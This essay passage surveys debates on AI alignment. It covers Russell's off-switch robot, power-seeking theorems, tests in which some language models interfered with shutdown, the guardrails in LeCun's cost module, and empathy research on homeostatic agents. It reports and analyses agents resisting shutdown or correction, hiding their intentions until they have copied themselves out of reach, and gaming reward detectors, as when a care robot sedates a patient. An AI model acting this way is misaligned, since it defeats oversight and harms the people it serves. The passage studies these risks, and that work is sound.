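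Byrnes also responds to LeCun's plan to fix objectives as problems appear. Developers of reinforcement learning systems already work this way. They train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to go well for quite a while. But an agent that plans well enough will treat its programmers' corrections as another obstacle and plan around it, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions until it had copied itself somewhere the programmers couldn't reach. Facebook's ranking software couldn't do this, so the company's success in correcting it is little evidence that programmers could correct a more capable agent.

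Byrnes expects machines to change abruptly from useful to dangerous. This is the most speculative part of his argument, because machines might at first resist correction clumsily, which would give their makers some warning, though the makers might not act on it.

### When the robot is unsure what people want

Russell wants to change the objective. In what he calls the standard model of AI, the objective is fixed and known. He would prefer machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid interfering with parts of the world whose value is unclear to them. In their exchange, Bengio liked this approach because such a machine would act cautiously when its actions might hurt someone.

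The coffee robot shows why uncertainty could help. Suppose it believes that people switch it off only when delivering the coffee would do harm, perhaps because the cup is about to spill on a child, and that this harm is worth −1. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is still 0.8. If it disables the switch, it has a 0.8 chance of a good delivery and a 0.2 chance of a harmful one. Subtracting 0.05 for disabling the switch leaves an expected value of 0.55, so the robot now has a reason to keep its off switch working.

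The result depends on the robot caring about its owner's wishes and on how far it trusts people's judgement. If it thinks some switch-offs are mistakes, the switch becomes less useful to it. With these numbers, it will go back to disabling the switch once it believes that fewer than three in eight switch-offs are justified. A robot that grows confident it knows better than its owner could therefore lose its reason to defer.

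### What the theorems prove

Zador's doubt about what is typical can also be studied mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what the best behaviour looks like across many possible goals. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2021, cites both the Scientific American essay and the Facebook argument.

They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across a range of goals. One of their examples assigns each state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, so having options raises its expected reward even before its goal is known.

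They then compare goals by reshuffling rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can settle in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a third of the possible reshuffles, so the best policy avoids it in the rest. With 1,000 other states, shutdown would be best in only one case in 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

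Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next step gets no benefit from having more options later, which fits what Byrnes says about time horizons. The theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally and can observe everything relevant, and that its world has a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, and only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the results to a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn and ones that are far from optimal.

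The method of counting goals is more vulnerable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either engineers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states is weak evidence of what a real agent will want. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which does seem more believable.

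He adds that real goals don't come from random reshuffles. Most reshuffles of a decent person's values might favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out decent. Upbringing made the difference, and he expects training to do the same for machines. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection is strong against claims about most possible goals, but weaker against the coffee example, where everyone knows the goal and the robot disables its switch anyway.

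Thorstad also distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what it will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will seize power. But if Byrnes is right that such concerns come from innate drives, a machine built without those drives would lack the concerns too, unless its engineers found another source for them.

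Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity, and he is right that resisting shutdown falls far short of that. The theorems don't show that resisting shutdown leads to disempowerment. But if a machine with no survival instinct would still stop people from switching it off, that alone somewhat weakens the argument in Zador and LeCun's essay.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney models agents with randomly generated final goals and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most of them. But he shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. A ship gives more power to an agent that wants to explore, and a laboratory gives more to one that wants to cure a disease. He thinks the claim predicts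 behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people would have most reason to fear.

### Evidence from language models

In 2019, LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That has changed, because developers now build agents around language models. As Tarsney describes them, these agents take an objective in ordinary language, plan how to achieve it and carry out the plan.

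In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether such models would let people shut them down during a task. Some models interfered with the shutdown in some trials, even when told to allow it, while others complied. The results varied with the wording of the instructions.

These tests are weak evidence about brain-like agents. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn from a reward function. Human writing is full of people and fictional computers that fight to stay alive. A language model might therefore resist shutdown because it has learned to continue that kind of story, without working out that staying on would help it finish its task. Its good behaviour might also come from imitating human text.

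Thorstad draws a more hopeful lesson from language models. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. But the question was about an imaginary case, and the model had nothing to gain by answering differently. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like agent might understand these reasons equally well and still not care about them.

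The contrast is only partial, though, because language models also get some training from rewards. The more a model's behaviour comes from reward, the more we should be able to learn about brain-like agents from its response to shutdown, although the model will still have been trained first on human writing.

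## Can engineers write safe drives by hand?

In the 2019 debate with Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun said that engineers would put safeguards into a machine's objective. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, presents a design that includes a place for these safeguards. The paper is mostly about making machines more capable, and its suggestions for making them kind take up a few sentences. But those sentences concern a specific module with a specific job, so we can work out what the module would do.

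### How the machine makes a decision

LeCun's design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data, and the world model predicts how that state would change if the machine took certain actions. The actor proposes actions. The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls "energy" and compares to discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and their energy, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

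The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and nothing the machine learns can change it. The intrinsic cost holds the drives, such as pain when something overloads a joint, hunger when the battery is low, curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy. LeCun compares it to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It looks up a past state in memory, estimates the intrinsic cost that came later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error. This lets the machine account for consequences too distant to simulate.

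When a decision needs thought, the machine goes through a loop:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, repeating steps 2 to 4 as necessary.
6. The machine carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again.
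7. The memory stores the states and costs, which the critic later learns from.

The cost of a state s is C(s) = Σ uᵢICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼTCⱼ(s). Each IC is a fixed drive, each TC is one of the critic's learned predictions, and the weights u and v determine how much each one counts. The cost of a plan is the sum of C(s) over the states it is expected to lead to.

### A robot with a guardrail

Suppose a care robot has to change a patient's dressing. Its intrinsic cost has two terms, each with a weight of 1. The first adds 1 for every step that the old dressing stays on. The second adds a score for human distress, from 0 (calm) to 10 (agony). The robot plans three steps ahead, and we ignore the critic for now.

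If the robot rips the dressing off immediately, the expected penalty is 6 for distress and nothing after that. If it gives a mild painkiller and waits, the expected penalty is 1 for each of two steps of delay and 1 for slight distress on the third, for a total of 3. It therefore gives the painkiller.

The distress term is what LeCun calls a guardrail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an intrinsic cost that includes "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". The robot simulates the plan and rejects it, so it doesn't need to hurt a patient to learn that ripping is bad. LeCun also thinks an objective is easier to write than a rule for every situation, and more robust, since the robot can find a new way to meet it when conditions change. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference should alter the intrinsic cost, because otherwise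 the machine's behaviour could drift.

However, the configurator can change the weights. If it reduces the weight on distress to 0.25 so that the robot concentrates on finishing, ripping has a penalty of 1.5 and waiting has a penalty of 2.25. The robot then rips the dressing off, although the distress formula hasn't changed. Engineers would have to fix a minimum weight for each guardrail as well as its formula.

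The design also lets the robot act from habit. Once it has planned many dressing changes, it can train a fast policy to imitate the results, and this policy chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. A habit formed on adults might be too rough for a child, and no guardrail would stop it. Engineers could probably fix both problems, for instance by checking habitual actions against the cost before the robot carries them out, but Byrnes's objections are harder to deal with.

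### What AMI Labs promises

LeCun was already making the safety claim at Meta. In a Paris talk partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which rely on fine-tuning. In *Real World. Real Intelligence*, his company, AMI Labs, now lists "controllable and safe" as the fourth property of the systems it is building, after understanding the real world, persistent memory, and reasoning and planning.

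AMI Labs wants to enter fields such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare because safety and controllability matter there, according to its mission statement, quoted in *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*. Serena, an investor, describes systems that plan "under real-world constraints, with an emphasis on safety and reliability" on its page *AMI Labs*. The company had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to a Brown University (2026) report on a talk by LeCun.

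These statements describe what the company intends to build and include no test results. We wouldn't learn much about the guardrails from a robot that behaves well on an ordinary ward. A better test would be to give a strong planner a task that it could do more easily by getting round a guardrail, and see whether it finds a way.

### Two ways to get distress wrong

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make the machine LeCun proposes kind or controllable. LeCun suggests that a robot should find people's pain unpleasant, but doesn't explain how it would recognise pain from input such as video, which is a stream of numbers with none labelled as distress.

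Byrnes guesses that an engineer might have people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is in pain or praising the robot. The engineer would then train a neural network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. The care robot's distress term could be a network of this kind.

The robot now considers a third plan, in which it heavily sedates the patient and then changes the dressing. The delay adds 1 to the total, but her face stays slack, so the distress score is 0 throughout. With a total of 1, this plan scores better than the painkiller. The network may have rated her face correctly, but the engineers gave the robot a measure of how upset she looks when they wanted it to care about her welfare.

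In Byrnes's own, more extreme example, an AI straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, and they become so delirious that they keep thanking it. He guesses that a machine with these drives would be pretty likely to fail in this general way, though not necessarily in this exact way. He also imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger its frozen network by mistake. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain textures produce absurdly good scores. Step 5 of LeCun's loop makes such discoveries more likely, because the actor searches for anything that lowers the cost, including mistakes in the network.

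Even with a perfect distress detector, the critic could still be wrong. Patients on this ward ring a bell when they are in pain, so the robot's memory contains many cases in which a ringing bell came before a high distress score, and the critic learns to predict high distress when a bell rings. This prediction is good until the robot considers unplugging the bell. The critic then predicts low distress, but a patient who falls won't be able to call for help.

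LeCun's design partly remedies this. When the robot finds the patient on the floor, the detector will register her distress and the critic can learn from it, but only after one accident has happened. Byrnes is more worried about machines that can invent new technology, since they could choose actions unlike anything in their memory, and the first mistake might be too large to reverse.

A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the machine's own representation of the world rather than from raw video, as LeCun also says in his paper. This could help in the case of the sedated patient, because a good representation would include her health as well as her expression. Byrnes agreed that the detector might make fewer mistakes, but he thought that labelling would become harder, because people would have to rate internal states that they don't know how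 to read. If a patient feels physically well but is frightened, the right rating might depend on which of these the machine is attending to.

He also noticed a conflict in the design. The world model keeps learning, so its representation changes, but the intrinsic cost has to stay the same. A pattern that represented a frightened patient when engineers froze the detector might represent something else a year later. This is probably his most serious objection, because it applies even if the original labels were perfect.

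Another reader suggested making the world model learn very slowly, with little change at its higher levels over any five-year period, so that the safety modules and the public could keep up. That might work, but such a machine would be slow to form new concepts, and LeCun wants machines that pick up new skills as quickly as people do.

### LeCun's side of the argument

LeCun treats AI safety as an engineering problem, like making cars or aircraft safe. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* covers his 2023 answers on alignment, in which he compared the problem to making turbojets safe. In the 2019 debate, he similarly expected people to correct bad objectives as problems appeared. This is a reasonable approach to the unplugged bell, because the hospital would soon find out and the engineers could add a term for keeping it plugged in.

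It fits less well with an intrinsic cost that nobody may modify from outside. LeCun presumably means to prevent tampering while the machine is running, and would let engineers install a better cost in the next version. But a capable planner might resist the update, as the coffee robot might resist being switched off, if its current cost rated the new version's slower dressing changes as worse.

A commenter on the same page understood LeCun to say that societies already align people and governments through moral education and laws. The commenter objected that people still hurt one another, many governments have awful laws, and people break laws all the time. This objection is fair if the standard is perfect behaviour. Laws restrain most people reasonably well, but they rely on police and courts that are stronger than any one offender.

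LeCun's defenders could also say that Byrnes expects too much from a vision paper in which every module is only a sketch, an objection Byrnes anticipated. He compares the paper to a proposal to bioengineer a new intelligent species and leave for later the question of whether it will care about humans. He thinks researchers should stop other work on such a project until they have answered that question, because nobody knows whether it can be answered, and finding an answer could take longer than making the species intelligent.

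He grants that human kindness is evidence that a solution exists, since a brain-like design produced it, but he doesn't think the evidence is strong. Perhaps people become kind only if they grow up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, and AI developers couldn't feasibly provide all that.

### Designing a reward function

LeCun's intrinsic cost is essentially a reward function with the sign reversed, so he faces the same problem that Byrnes works on. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers neglect the reward function, a small piece of code with an enormous effect. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were swapped, the same program would become superb at losing. Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs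 on choosing the reward and the rest on how to maximise it.

He uses lying to show why the choice is difficult. The code can only punish the lies it detects, so in practice a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though only the first sounds like a good idea. The care robot's distress term has the same weakness, because it can only respond to distress that shows.

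A commenter on the post drew a parallel with language models, whose developers describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and have another model turn the description into a reward. Engineers could then write "respect the patient's wishes" instead of a formula. Byrnes doubts this would transfer to a brain-like AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he doesn't know how to take a complicated goal described in words and make it the motive of a relentless optimiser. The judging model would also have blind spots, and the planner would have an incentive to find them.

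Byrnes has two broad plans. *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, calls the results "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". To build a controlled AGI, engineers try to set the machine's desires directly, so that it wants to obey people, follow the law or invent a better solar cell. To build a social-instinct AGI, they write innate drives like those behind human compassion, and the machine develops its own values from them.

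By December 2025 he thought both plans had severe problems. He had come to see them as two points on a spectrum, and said he thought "the whole spectrum stinks". *My AGI safety research* (2025) explains that directly planted desires work badly in a machine that keeps learning, because its concepts will change after the engineers finish. His main worry about social instincts is that they may produce decent behaviour only in agents that live among humans, at human speed and with roughly equal power.

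### Copying social instincts

Most of Byrnes's effort has gone into the second plan, which requires knowing how human instincts work. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he published in 2024 and revised in May 2026, addresses a version of the problem that distress poses for LeCun. The steering subsystem has to react to a friend's sadness, but the brain learns the concept of a sad friend only after birth.

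Byrnes's answer is that a learned predictor, like the one in his account of laughter, comes to associate certain thoughts with a person's own fear. When that person imagines a frightened friend, part of the same pattern becomes active, and the steering subsystem can react to it without an inborn concept of friends. He says this hypothesis needs much more experimental data, including maps of the brain's wiring.

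He identifies four rewards that such a circuit could produce:

| Reward | What feels good | Would Byrnes put it in an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend is happy | Yes |
| Approval | A friend thinks well of me | Yes |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy is suffering | No |
| Provocation | An enemy is upset with me | No |

Deleting spite might have side effects. Byrnes's circuit relies on briefly simulating another person's feelings, and a machine with no capacity for spite might simulate a spiteful person badly. He suggests that engineers may need to include spite at a very low level, or only during training.

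Sympathy alone wouldn't protect the patient. Byrnes expects a machine with only sympathy to maximise pleasure, which would bring back the heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. In people, he argues, the wish for friends' approval grows into pride in being honest or considerate, even when nobody is watching. A robot with that kind of pride would want to be considerate, so it would ask the patient before sedating her.

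### What remained unsolved in 2026

Byrnes's goal for 2026 was to make progress towards either pseudocode for a reward function and its training environment or a proof that no solution exists. In July, after four months of work on applying the instincts to AGI, he wrote notes containing a sketch of the ingredients and a long list of doubts.

One ingredient is a set of emotion concepts that the reward function can use. Byrnes leans towards training the machine on a lot of video of people, then having programmers look inside it for concepts such as sadness and label them. He would also use ordinary face and speech detectors to make it pay attention to humans, and have it talk to real people so that it learns to value their approval. No complete model of human emotions exists to guide the labelling, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

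The labels also raise the problem of the frozen detector again. If programmers keep training the machine on new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the machine's concepts will change and the old labels will lose their meaning. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but tentatively prefers to keep training, partly because human societies already live with that risk.

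He isn't sure how strong Sympathy Reward should be either. If it is too strong, it will overwhelm the machine's pride in respecting people, and if too weak, it will have no effect. He argues that a workable range should exist in between, but he can't say where it is. The machine also has to sympathise with the right things, since one that ignores people would be dangerous and one that worries about teddy bears would waste resources.

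Pride could fail too. Many people behave well partly because they might get caught, and a machine far more powerful than its makers would have little to fear from being caught. Byrnes thinks some forms of pride could survive such a difference in power, but not automatically. If the machine learns its virtues by winning approval from particular people, he expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest earns the approval.

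He would rather begin with an innate dislike of confusion. He believes his own grew into pride in working out what is true and telling other people. His favourite plan, which he says he expects to fail, is to build a machine with a similar temperament, give it read-only access to books and websites, and have it advise people on the dangers of more powerful AI.

His next project is to compare the research on human personality with his theory of innate drives. He suspects that people differ partly because the same drives are stronger in some than in others. If he can work out which drive strengths tend to produce an honest and considerate adult, he will have a better idea of what numbers to put in the reward function.

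## Could machines with bodily needs learn to care about others?

Some neuroscientists who study emotion would give a machine a body that can run short of power or break. They think a machine with needs of its own would have a reason to care what happens to it, and could build on that to learn to care about others. By contrast, Jeff Hawkins would leave hunger and fear out of a machine, and Steven Byrnes would write its social drives by hand.

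### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without saying whose goals they mean. A chess program plays to win because its programmers wanted it to, and losing does it no harm. Man and Damasio think an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation, as living things do. They look to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, because a soft body can stretch and tear, and sensors throughout it could register the damage.

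Researchers who propose giving machines bodily needs hope that such a machine's actions would mean something to it, because those actions could leave it better or worse off. They also hope it would have grounds for empathy, since a machine that had nearly run out of power would have something in common with a hungry person.

According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense danger to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety. That seems too strong, since a laptop dims its screen when its battery runs low and few people think it feels anxious. Man and Damasio themselves use a more careful phrase, the "artificial equivalent of feeling". For the people around such a machine, whether the feelings improve its behaviour matters more than whether they are real.

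Both men also co-wrote a more urgent proposal, *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which argues that robots need empathy to keep them from making harmful and irreversible decisions. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone else feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it has concentrated on recognising feelings or acting them out. They say that only a machine that is itself vulnerable and has both kinds of empathy will protect human welfare.

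USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, explains the comparison with sociopaths. Human sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain but still fear the consequences for themselves, while an AI system has neither concern nor fear to restrain it.

Hawkins could reply that sociopaths hurt people because they want something, and a machine without drives would want nothing. But Stuart Russell's coffee robot was dangerous with only a goal, because the goal gave it a reason to resist being switched off. Fear for itself might make the robot more dangerous by giving it a second reason. Fear also restrains sociopaths only while somebody can punish them.

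### Feeling as a gauge of need

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, gives bodily needs an even larger role. He thinks that consciousness is fundamentally feeling, and that a feeling registers whether a creature is moving towards or away from the conditions it needs to survive. In *Mark Solms* (2025), a podcast interview from the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), he traces feeling to the upper brainstem. Part of his evidence is that children born without a cortex still giggle when tickled and howl when hurt. If he is right, Hawkins's artificial neocortex would have no feelings.

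The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. Solms thinks a computer would if it had to maintain its own power supply and temperature to go on existing. He insists that it must have several needs, and that meeting one must not make up for neglecting another. For example, someone who is dangerously thirsty and very tired can't fix both problems by going to sleep.

The University of Cape Town's *The matter of consciousness* describes how Solms and Karl Friston reduced this account of feeling to algorithms that an artificial agent can run. By September 2025, Solms's team had a virtual agent with three needs. It lives in a grid world with four seasons. Where the agent can find what it needs changes with the season, and it can climb a hill to see which season it is. The team is also building a virtual-reality version for human volunteers, who can report what they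 feel as they move around.

Solms advises Conscium, the London company that works on machine consciousness, and the wiki PrivacyTools lists him as the leader of Conscium's research in that area. He said he would be very disappointed if his agent could not pass some agreed tests for feeling within three to five years. He also said the agent was less intelligent than a zebrafish, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a capable machine would treat people.

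Calum Chace, one of Solms's interviewers, suggested that a conscious superintelligence might be the safest kind, because it would understand what people mean by pain and might feel empathy. Solms thought the idea was plausible but didn't accept it. He said that people are the most intelligent creatures we know of, and they are dangerous to one another and to the rest of the planet. Chace replied that millions of strangers live side by side in cities without attacking each other, which chimpanzees could not do. Solms answered that greater intelligence brings both nicer and worse behaviour.

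Chace had asked about consciousness and Solms answered about intelligence, so the reply only partly addressed the question. Torturers are still a problem for Chace's argument, since they are conscious and know what pain is like. They can inflict it because another person's pain doesn't count against their goals the way their own does.

### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned bodily need into a reward function. Each need has a current level h and a set level h*. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set levels together:

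D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises as the animal moves away from its set levels. The reward for an action is the fall in drive it causes, or D before the action minus D after it.

If n is 2 and m is 1, the drive for a single need is the squared distance from its set level. An agent with a set level of 1 and an energy level of 0.4 has a drive of 0.6 squared, or 0.36. A meal that adds 0.2 to its energy level reduces the drive to 0.16, which gives a reward of 0.20. A second meal of the same size gives 0.12 and a third gives 0.04. A fourth would take the agent past its set level and give a reward of −0.04. A homeostatic reward is therefore safer in one respect than a reward for a bank balance, because the agent has no incentive to go past its set level.

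Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that seeks this reward will also keep its body as stable as it can, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Without that condition, the agent in the example would receive a total reward of 0.36 for going from 0.4 to 1 whether it ate straight away or nearly starved first. The theory was meant for animals, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to their appetite for salt.

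The formula has no term for any other agent. Suppose agent A has an energy level of 0.9, agent B has 0.4, and A can give B 0.2. If A does so, its level falls to 0.7 and its drive rises by 0.08, from 0.01 to 0.09. B's level rises to 0.6, and its drive falls by 0.20.

If A cares only about its own drive, giving has a reward of −0.08, however precisely A knows B's level. To make A share, someone has to add B's drive to A's with a weight w, so that A tries to reduce D(A) + w × D(B). Giving then has a reward of 0.20w − 0.08, which is positive only if w is above 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, for example, the reward is 0.02. With a negative weight, A would be better off if B starved, like a torturer who benefits from a victim's suffering.

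The threshold also depends on A's own energy level. If A starts at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same gift raises its drive by 0.16, so it will share only if the weight is above 0.8. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would share when it had plenty of energy and stop when it was short.

### Sharing food

Man and Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University used simulations to test whether agents with needs would come to help each other. The first set-up in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, can only wait.

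At each step the Possessor either eats or passes the food across. Whoever gets the food has high energy. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays low until it is fed. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps, and it can last at most 2,000. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs for each:

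- The first had only its own need and could not observe the Partner's energy.
- The second could observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- The third could not observe it, but half of the Partner's drive counted as its own. They call this affective empathy.
- The fourth had both.

The first Possessor rarely passed any food, and training did not make its runs longer. The second did no better, although it could observe that the Partner was starving. The third and fourth, which shared in the Partner's drive, kept both agents going for long periods. The third had to guess when the Partner needed food, so it passed food very often as a precaution. The fourth passed it mainly when the Partner was low.

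This fits poorly with the simplest version of Man and Damasio's hope, since the first two Possessors had a need and could starve but still didn't help. It fits better with Christov-Moore and colleagues' call for affective empathy as well as vulnerability.

However, the result follows almost directly from the reward. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own drive. Even the threat of the run ending gives it no reason to share, because a well-fed agent has no drive left to reduce and so no further reward to lose. A well-fed Possessor that passes food to a hungry Partner runs a 10% risk of the same hunger. If the reward also counts the Partner's drive, passing the food would be worthwhile one step ahead at any weight on that drive above 0.1, and Yoshida and Man used 0.5.

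The next two tasks were harder. In a corridor with five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other. In an open field, both agents could move and feed each other, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner brought food. Again, the agents learned to help only when they shared each other's drives. In one run, an agent collected a pellet, returned to its stranded partner and fed it until it could move again.

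The field is the most interesting of the three, because a selfish agent might have gained by keeping alive a partner that could rescue it later. But the incentive was weak, because the discount factor that Yoshida and Man used made rewards more than a hundred or so steps away count for little, and an agent had only about a 5% chance of an accident in a hundred steps. Agents that looked further ahead might have learned to trade favours without any shared drive. Trading favours would be useful between equals, but it would give a machine no reason to help people once it no longer needed them.

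Yoshida and Man say plainly that they added concern for the Partner to the reward in all three settings, so the agents learned only how to act on it.

### Reading a partner's face

The 2024 simulation gave agents the Partner's true energy level, information that no robot will have about a person. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, removed this information. They instead gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network calculated from its energy. The Possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression. It then applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression and added half of the estimated drive to its own.

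This is roughly how someone who winces when they stub a toe might understand another person's wince. It worked well in the corridor, measured by the average run length in steps. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of the Partner's raw expression only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation of the Partner's decoded expression only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
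| Shared drive only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Shared drive and raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Shared drive and decoded expression | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Reading the Partner's state again did not help unless the Possessor also shared the Partner's drive. With a shared drive, a trained decoder made a clear difference only when the Possessor could also observe the Partner's expression. With a shared drive alone, the ranges of results with and without a trained decoder overlap a great deal.

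In the right-hand column, Possessors with an untrained decoder kept both agents alive three to five times as long as those with no shared drive, even though an untrained decoder turns the Partner's expression into a more or less arbitrary number. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and it did not happen in the simpler food-passing task. They suggest it may be related to energy being a continuous quantity in the corridor. Perhaps some of the arbitrary numbers happened to fall when the Partner ate. If so, a Possessor could appear to care while responding to something other than the Partner's need, and an observer who only measured how long the agents survived would not notice.

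The decoder also relies on both agents producing expressions in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man defend this as a reasonable assumption for animals of one species, but it isn't for a robot and a person. A robot that has learned what its own low battery looks like from the outside has learned very little about grief, so someone would have to teach it human expressions separately.

The 2025 agents learned to recognise need, which is real progress on detecting distress, but they didn't learn to care about it. Their caring still depended on a hand-set weight of 0.5.

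### Pain in a spiking network

The brain-inspired AI group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences copies more of the biology. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an agent that can feel a kind of artificial pain and recognise it in others. The agent's task is based on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

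Their agent predicts where each move will take it. When it hits a dangerous object, its controls malfunction, so a command to go right takes it left. They call the gap between the predicted and actual positions free energy, and count any gap above zero as pain. This definition is broad, since a robot that slipped on a wet floor would also count as being in pain.

The agent learns to recognise pain in four steps:

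1. Pain activates 20 of the 40 neurons that represent emotion.
2. Those neurons activate movement neurons, which turn the agent red. This stands in for crying or grimacing.
3. About 200 milliseconds later, the agent perceives that it is red, while its movement neurons are still firing.
4. Because the two groups fire together, the connections between them strengthen.

After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red is enough to activate the agent's pain neurons, even when the red is on another agent. Mirror neurons respond both to performing an action and to seeing it. A few movement neurons learn not to fire when the agent is only watching, so it doesn't turn red itself. This lets the agent tell its own pain from another's.

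In the rescue task, the trained agent stands in a safe zone next to a switch. A second agent wanders behind a wall, hits the dangerous object and turns red. The first agent's pain neurons fire. Through reinforcement learning, it finds that pressing the switch opens a passage that lets the second agent escape and recover, and that the first agent's own pain then stops.

The experiment's main achievement is that the agent learned through training to link seeing red with feeling pain. Feng and colleagues built in the motive, setting the agent up to get rid of pain, and to do so by helping when the pain came from someone else. They report no comparison with an agent that lacked the empathy network, so it is hard to tell how much the network contributed to the rescue and how much came from ordinary learning with a reward.

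A later paper from the group, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), partly fills this gap by varying the amount of empathy. Zhao, Sun and colleagues added inhibitory neurons that can turn the shared feeling up or down, and found that agents with more empathy made more altruistic choices. They say this agrees with psychological experiments on people. The food example would also predict this result, since the inhibitory neurons seem to do much the same job as the weight w.

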